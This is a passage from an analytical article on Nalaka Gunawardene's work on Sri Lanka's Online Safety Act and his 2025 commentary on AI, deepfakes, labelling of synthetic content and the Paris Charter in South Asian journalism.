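Opponents filed 54 petitions against the bill, according to The Morning (2025), a Colombo newspaper. The Supreme Court found that Parliament could pass the bill by a simple majority only if it amended 31 clauses. Attempts to improve the text further failed. Wijedasa reports that the Attorney General insisted on the version the court had studied and the changes it had specified.

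Parliament passed the bill on 24 January 2024, by 108 votes to 62 according to NDTV's *Sri Lankan Parliament Approves Controversial Online Safety Bill*. The government said the law was needed to address online fraud, abuse and false statements that affect national security, Reuters reported in *Sri Lanka parliament passes bill to regulate online content* (2024). Within weeks, the national Human Rights Commission objected that the Act left out several of the changes the court had required, according to Wijedasa's *Online Safety Law*. If the Commission was right, the bill had needed a two-thirds majority, or 150 votes in the 225-seat Parliament. M. A. Sumanthiran, a Tamil National Alliance MP and senior lawyer, asked the Supreme Court to declare the law void on these grounds, but the Act remained in force.

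The rule on appointments changed before the bill became law, and the Act made the President's choices subject to approval by the Constitutional Council, which vets senior public appointments. LIRNEasia's *Suggested Amendments to the Online Safety Act No 09 of 2024* (2025) warned that even this wording could cause confusion. After the law passed, Gunawardene said that the government had rejected an exemption for satire.

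### "Salvage mode"

The government had quickly promised to amend the Act, and Gunawardene was one of four outside advisers who helped draft the amendments. According to Wijedasa, the others were Kalansooriya, the lawyer Jagath Wickramanayake and Jayantha Fernando, an expert on digital law. The Morning names a senior police officer in place of Kalansooriya. The four advisers had no official status. Gunawardene said, "We are in salvage mode," and called the arrangement "back-channel communication".

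He told Wijedasa that the Act was intentionally ambiguous, with definitions so vague that people couldn't tell what was an offence. He admitted that the amendments did not change the definitions much. They tried to narrow some of the offences instead.

Several of the changes would have helped ordinary users. The draft deleted Section 19, which punished false statements intended to cause mutiny in the armed forces, or to alarm the public and so lead someone else to commit an offence. Critics considered it one of the Act's most dangerous clauses because it could be interpreted so broadly. Section 18 made it a crime to cheat by pretending to be someone else online, which could have applied to whistleblowers, journalists and gay or transgender people who used accounts under other names. The government refused a proposal to delete this section too, but as a compromise, using an assumed name would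 be punishable only if the person used the account to commit another offence under the Act.

Internet companies gained more from the draft. Under the Act, a service provider or platform that disobeyed the commission committed a crime. The draft replaced this with a duty to take "all reasonably practicable steps to comply", and protected companies and their staff from civil and criminal liability when they acted carefully and in good faith. Companies would also help the commission write a code of practice. If they missed the deadline, the commission would write it with local telecommunications firms.

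Wickramanayake argued for this leniency because the police relied on informal help from the platforms in criminal investigations, and a company at risk of prosecution could refuse to hand over information that might incriminate it. Gunawardene likewise said that the companies would remain accountable, but in a way that let them cooperate with the authorities. This was close to the position he had quoted from Kaye in 2018, so he had not suddenly moved to the industry's side.

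The Cabinet approved the package, and the government presented an amendment bill to Parliament in August 2024. The bill would have removed the commission's power to order internet companies to block access to a site, The Sunday Times reported in *Bill to tone down powers of Online Safety Commission*. It would also have excluded metaphor used in good faith from the definition of a false statement (Government of Sri Lanka, 2024), a small step towards the exemption for satire that Gunawardene said had failed. The President dissolved Parliament for elections shortly afterwards, so it never debated the bill.

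### Criticism of the amendments

Critics argued in March 2024 that the amendments served internet companies and kept a bad law in place. Sanjana Hattotuwa, a researcher on online disinformation and the founding editor of Groundviews, conceded that the advisers had offered them in good faith but remained critical of the result. Hattotuwa (2025), in *Sri Lanka's Online Safety Act*, judged that the amendments had mainly indemnified the industry, although he wrote as if they had already become law. Darshatha Gamage, a digital rights activist, similarly told The Morning that the bill lifted the companies' liability but changed nothing for the public.

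Gunawardene does not seem to have replied to this criticism directly. He came closest in early 2025, when he told The Morning that the bill "may not go the full length" but was a first attempt to reduce some of the Act's problems. He also said that some people wanted no law on the subject and others wanted some form of regulation, but did not say which he preferred. In the same article, Wickramanayake called for complete repeal and a new law, though he thought the amendments would make the existing Act much better.

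Gamage's complaint goes too far, because the changes to Sections 18 and 19 and the end of the blocking power would have mattered to anyone who posted online. But the critics were right that the changes favoured the companies over users. The companies obtained most of what they had asked for, while users would still have faced a law whose central terms were, by Gunawardene's own account, vague.

It is harder to judge whether the advisers helped the Act survive. The ministry had ruled out repeal in early 2024, so refusing to help would probably have left the Act unchanged. But a government under pressure at home and abroad could cite the amendments as a reason to keep it. In a January 2017 newspaper article, Gunawardene had written that civil society groups must engage with politics but should not let parties use them. His work on the Act was political engagement of the kind he had urged, but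 it risked letting the government use him.

### The law since the 2024 elections

The change of government restrained the Act more than the amendments had. Anura Kumara Dissanayake, who won the presidency in September 2024, had promised to remove its restrictions on free expression. In January 2025 the government announced that it would not implement the Act in its original form (Tennekoon, 2025, *Online Safety Act enforcement halted*). The commission did not yet exist, but the Act's offences were already in force. In November 2024 a court had reportedly given a businessman a suspended sentence under the Act over audio recordings about a state minister.

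In August 2025 the government asked the public for comments on both the Act and the 2024 amendment bill, so the advisers' work could still influence the outcome. LIRNEasia welcomed the notice because the public had never been able to comment on the original law. The International Commission of Jurists asked for more than adjustments (*ICJ calls for repeal or substantial revision of Online Safety Act*, 2025). The revision went slowly. In January 2026, according to Sri Lanka Brief, a deputy minister said it was almost complete but still needed translation and Cabinet approval.

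Meanwhile an MP, Ravi Karunanayake, had presented a bill to abolish the Act, the Parliament of Sri Lanka's *Online Safety (Repeal)* (2025). The Parliament of Sri Lanka's *Business of the House for June 23, 2026* (2026) records that the bill passed its second reading that day and went to a committee. Three days later, Citizen News' *President Announces Plans to Revise Online Safety Act* reported that Dissanayake had told Parliament the government would not enforce the Act in its existing form and was preparing a revised version. Repeal and revision are compatible if a new law replaces the Act, but Dissanayake seems to have been promising to revise the regulation rather than end it. No later vote appears to have taken place, so in early December 2026 the Act seems to be still on the statute book and the repeal bill still in committee.

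## Artificial intelligence and South Asian journalism, 2025 to 2026

While the Online Safety Act awaited revision, Gunawardene turned to the effect of AI on newsrooms. On 4 May 2025 he spoke in Kathmandu at a regional UNESCO conference for World Press Freedom Day. He was on the opening panel with the Indian journalist Pankaj Pachauri and LIRNEasia's chief executive, Helani Galpaya (LIRNEasia, 2025). He remembered a few dozen people attending, while The Himalayan Times (2025) reported over 100 from six countries. He expanded the talk into an article, *Media’s AI use needs strong ethical framework and reality checks* (Daily FT, 2025), published on 20 May. It seems to be his latest substantial statement on the subject.

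### Boon and bane

Gunawardene began with history, writing that people tend to be dazzled by a new technology or to imagine the worst. He wanted a more measured response. The printing press put medieval copyists out of work but created new kinds of jobs. Clarke had found the same example reassuring in their 2003 interview, but Gunawardene was less confident. He thought that current technologies change faster and have more unintended consequences, so each brings both benefits and risks, and policymakers have to work on both together.

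That is too general to help an editor decide which uses to allow. More helpfully, he noted that AI can transcribe interviews, summarise documents, analyse data and translate, leaving reporters more time for investigations. He warned that the same tools can amplify bias, make it easier to spy on journalists and their sources, and worsen online abuse, especially of women. He took these warnings largely from UNESCO and gave no South Asian case of surveillance or abuse.

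Sri Lankan newsrooms had barely started using AI. At a panel in Colombo that April, a manager at the broadcaster TV Derana said that some outlets were trying it for transcription and summaries, and called for guidelines and training (Kandaramage, 2025, *Experts unpack how AI is rewriting journalism’s future*). Gunawardene pointed out that journalists had in a sense used AI for two decades, through Google's search engine.

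The conference took its theme, "Reporting in the Brave New World", from Aldous Huxley's novel, which Gunawardene wrongly described as a world where human agency is "all but lost to intelligent machines". The novel has no such machines. Its human rulers keep order by growing people in bottles, conditioning them as children and supplying a pleasure drug. The error does not affect his argument, but it is surprising from someone who worked for a science fiction writer for two decades. His description is also the closest the article comes to the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI. Otherwise he wrote only about harms to the media and harms done through it.

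### Synthetic content without labels

Generative AI uses existing data to produce new text, images, audio or video on a person's instructions. Gunawardene worried most that audiences can no longer tell this synthetic content from authentic content unless its creator labels it. He thought the problem was worst for news photographs and recordings.

His example came from the weekend of the conference, when Donald Trump posted an AI image of himself dressed as the pope. Pachauri said that millions of young social media users in India believed Trump had succeeded Pope Francis. The number looks like a guess, and Gunawardene repeated it without a source, although he had criticized careless reporting on kidney disease.

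When he wrote, India had gone further than any other country in the region in requiring labels on AI content. Since January 2025, its Election Commission had required parties and candidates to label campaign material that AI had generated or significantly altered. A ministry advisory in March 2024 had also required online platforms to label AI content, especially if it could spread misinformation. He described labelling in the rest of South Asia, including Sri Lanka, as a voluntary ethical duty that many outlets ignored.

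Sri Lanka did have one official rule on AI by then. *Biased by Design?*, a study of chatbots by Democracy Reporting International, quotes the Election Commission's media guidelines of March 2025 for that year's local elections. They told "administrators of the internet" to ensure that AI programs did not spread false or distorted information about candidates. It is unclear who these administrators are. The rule covers whether content is true but does not require anyone to disclose how it was made, so Gunawardene's description holds. A year later Democracy Reporting International was still recommending clear, enforceable rules on AI-generated political content in Sri Lanka, according to the Daily FT's *New study warns of moderate to high AI-driven risks to electoral integrity* (2026).

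Labels would help readers of honest outlets but would do much less about deliberate disinformation, because people who fabricate a recording to deceive have no reason to label it.

### Deepfakes and shallow fakes in the 2024 elections

A deepfake is a convincing fake image or recording, now usually made with AI, of someone doing or saying something they did not. The best-known Sri Lankan case, in Gunawardene's view, was a November 2023 video of a woman claiming to be Dwaraka, daughter of the leader of the Tamil Tigers, the separatist army defeated in 2009. People believe Dwaraka died with her family at the end of the war. Gunawardene relied on Indian and Sri Lankan intelligence agencies in calling the video a deepfake and cited no technical analysis.

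But he argued in Kathmandu that in much of South Asia a shallow fake, made with ordinary editing software, is enough to mislead the public. He and others had expected many deepfakes in Sri Lanka's presidential and parliamentary elections in late 2024, but he wrote that shallow fakes were more abundant and "arguably just as effective in misleading some voters". Deepak Adhikari, an investigative journalist in Kathmandu, agreed with him that people had exaggerated the danger of AI disinformation.

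There is better evidence of how common each kind of fake was than of what effect it had, but nobody seems to have published a count of both kinds. AI fakes certainly existed. On 2 September 2024, an Election Commission source said that AI-generated videos of some candidates were circulating and that the commission lacked the know-how to debunk them, according to the Daily Mirror's *AI generated election related videos*. Some of the videos swapped candidates' heads for comic effect, which ordinary software can also do, so it can be hard to tell which kind of fake a video is. *Manufacturing Perception*, by the Sri Lankan election monitoring group PAFFREL, adds to the difficulty by treating AI images, edited videos and altered memes as one category.

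Many of the documented falsehoods did not need AI. Hashtag Generation, a non-profit that monitors social media, looked at posts from 1 to 13 September. Some claimed that 92% of postal voters had chosen Dissanayake, and others that Wickremesinghe had won 55% of the military vote, The Morning reported. Officials had not yet started counting postal votes. *Year in Review*, by the fact-checking site Fact Crescendo, describes posts from earlier in the year that falsely alleged an abnormal tax rise on telecommunications.

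Two larger studies are relevant, but neither tests his claim directly. The research for LIRNEasia's *Election Misinformation in Sri Lanka* (2024) predates the presidential vote, and its case study covers fact-checking in the 2019 and 2020 elections. It found an industry of parties, mainstream media and hired operators spreading false claims. The researchers sorted these claims mostly by target, such as a candidate or a government institution, rather than by the tools used to make them. Democracy Reporting International's 2026 risk assessment rated the danger from weak regulation as high, but found that documented cases of AI misuse were still limited.

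Meta, the owner of Facebook, said AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers examined during major elections in 2024, according to TelecomLive's *AI content made up less than 1% of election-related misinformation in 2024* (2024). The elections Meta listed include those in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, but not Sri Lanka's.

Gunawardene was therefore probably right that shallow fakes were more common. The main reason for doubt is that all this evidence depends on someone recognising a fake, and people are more likely to miss a good deepfake than a crude edit.

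He had much less evidence for his claim about their effect. To show that shallow fakes misled voters as effectively, a researcher would need to know how many people saw each kind and how many believed it. Gunawardene offered no survey or experiment, and his use of "arguably" and "some voters" suggests he knew this was an impression.

Sanjana Hattotuwa, who had criticised the Online Safety Act amendments, has studied how the 2024 campaigns reached voters. He described the methods in an interview with Samaraweera (2026), in *Elections and info disorders*. Campaigns paid cash to the administrators of Facebook pages that had built an audience with gossip or entertainment. Networks of these pages then posted the same political material at the same time. When readers reacted, Facebook's algorithm showed the posts to more people. Because the posts were not formal advertisements, they did not appear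 in Meta's public library of political ads, and regulators could not see what they had cost. Hattotuwa called this a "dark campaign finance ecosystem" in another article in The Morning.

Hattotuwa said that one text-message campaign reached all 27.6 million registered mobile numbers without the owners' consent, that 70% of users who engaged with election content read only the headline before sharing it, and that Dissanayake's campaign got five times as many Facebook shares as his two main rivals combined. He didn't explain in the interview how these figures were measured, and they cover reach and sharing, not persuasion. He attributed Dissanayake's shares to genuine popular support, so it would be hard to work out what effect any fake had on the result.

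Better data may never exist, because Meta closed CrowdTangle, the main tool for tracking public pages, in 2024. Groundviews (2024) published a warning during the presidential campaign that candidates' networks of proxy accounts had become "near impossible to study".

Hattotuwa's findings support Gunawardene's wider point that people should look at the whole information landscape instead of concentrating on AI. But they also suggest that comparing two kinds of fake is too narrow. In Hattotuwa's account, a campaign can frighten or anger voters without making a false claim, and the published interview does not mention deepfakes. Gunawardene asked readers to consider everything people see, online and offline, but he did not mention paid pages.

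### The Paris Charter

Gunawardene wrote that South Asian media should "get their houses in order" before AI overwhelms them, because an outlet that already verifies information and keeps its independence will find the new problems easier to deal with. His diagnosis was similar to the one in *Rebuilding Public Trust*. He wrote that some journalists did not know how to handle ethical dilemmas, and that some owners complained of censorship whenever anyone tried to hold them to account. "Local examples abound," he added, but he named none.

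In a case from Gunawardene's earlier work, outlets printed a supposed World Health Organization report on kidney disease, a mistake they would have avoided with one telephone call. A convincing video is harder to check. The Election Commission's difficulty in 2024 was a lack of technical skill, which good ethics would not have supplied. Ethics can still lead an editor to delay publication when nobody is sure whether something is genuine.

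As a starting point he recommended the Paris Charter on AI and Journalism, which Reporters Without Borders and 16 partner organisations published in November 2023. Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, chaired the commission of 32 people who wrote it, according to *EFJ and 16 partners support Paris Charter on AI and Journalism* (2023), a statement by the European Federation of Journalists. Gunawardene reduced its ten principles to four:

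- Ethics must govern the media's choice of technology.
- Humans must make all editorial decisions.
- The media must help society tell authentic content from synthetic content.
- The media must take part in global AI governance and protect the viability of journalism when they negotiate with technology companies.

Gunawardene's version mostly follows the wording of the text issued at the charter's launch, but he made the point about humans stricter. The launch text required human agency to "remain central in editorial decisions", which leaves room for software to make some of them. The charter accepts personalisation, in which a program chooses the stories each reader sees, as long as it upholds diversity. Gunawardene's version would seem to forbid it, although in his article he lists personalisation among the uses of AI in newsrooms without objecting to it.

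He also left out the most disputed principle, that AI systems should undergo independent evaluation before journalists use them. WAN-IFRA (2023), an international association of news publishers, helped draft the charter but declined to endorse it because of this requirement. It argued that AI changes too fast for such reviews, and that publishers are legally responsible for their content and should choose their own tools. A small Sinhala newspaper that adopted the charter based on Gunawardene's summary would not know about this requirement, which could be its most expensive obligation.

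The European Federation of Journalists regretted that the charter did not mention press councils, the bodies that hear complaints against the media. This seems a serious gap for South Asia, where, according to Gunawardene, many outlets treat ethics as optional.

He was open to South Asian media adopting the charter, adapting it or writing their own. The Asia-Pacific Broadcasting Union, to which many of the region's broadcasters belong, had already signed it. But he insisted that journalists and media managers lead the process, "not theory-laden media academics". He gave no reason beyond that remark. A better argument is that people who work to deadlines know which rules are practical and may be more willing to follow rules they wrote themselves. His position also fits his long-standing preference for self-regulation over state control. Still, he was entrusting reform to the people whose conduct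 he had just criticised and who had met *Rebuilding Public Trust* with silence.

### Sinhala and paper records

The last part of the article covers the limits of AI tools in South Asia. Language models learn from very large amounts of text, and relatively little digital text exists in Sinhala. Gunawardene wrote that the models' output was therefore worse in Sinhala than in English or Chinese, and invited readers to test this by giving ChatGPT the same prompt in two languages.

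Democracy Reporting International had just run a similar test. In April 2025 its researchers asked four chatbots 16 questions about the electoral process in English, Sinhala and Tamil, which produced 64 answers in each language. They graded 71.9% of the Sinhala answers as correct, against 68.8% in English and 64.1% in Tamil. The researchers saw a "clear linguistic inequality", but Sinhala had two more correct answers than English and five more than Tamil. The choice of chatbot mattered more. Google's Gemini gave false or misleading answers 10.4% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek did so 35.4% of the time.

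The test measured accuracy, not writing quality, so Gunawardene could still have been right that ChatGPT wrote more clumsily in Sinhala than in English. But its results count against any general claim that the tools were less reliable in Sinhala. Both observations are also dated, because developers have since replaced the chatbots of early 2025 with much stronger ones. Gunawardene expected the gap to narrow. Journalists were still discussing it in July 2026, when the Sri Lanka Press Institute's *Panel Discussion* (2026) on AI in newsrooms included "language challenges" among its topics.

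He cited another limitation raised by Galpaya, who told the conference that much of South Asia's public data is not digital or machine-readable. Many government agencies keep records on paper, and Gunawardene added that officials sometimes hold digital data but do not put it online. He concluded that journalists cannot use AI to analyse the paper records. That is too strong, since software can read a photographed page, but a reporter has to get the page first. In an example of the data problem from the chatbot study, all four chatbots gave wrong or outdated answers about the main candidates in the local elections when the Election Commission's website had no up-to-date list, a gap that more Sinhala training data would not have filled.

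Gunawardene feared that journalists with easy access to AI but no usable data would be on the wrong side of an "AI divide". He therefore urged South Asian media, both start-ups and established companies, to join international discussions on governing the internet and AI. "If we don't turn up", he wrote, nobody else would speak for the region. At the same conference, Republica reported, Sambridhi Gyawali, who runs a Nepali media company, called on technology companies to give Nepali media a level playing field.

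In February 2026 New Delhi hosted the AI Impact Summit, the first global meeting of its kind in the Global South. President Dissanayake attended and committed Sri Lanka to responsible and "human-centred" AI, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Sri Lanka Reaffirms Commitment to Responsible AI and Deepens Bilateral Engagements* (2026). But Gunawardene had asked for newsrooms to be represented, and the president does not represent them. Gunawardene's article did not say which meetings newsrooms should attend or how a small Sinhala or Tamil outlet would pay to send anyone.
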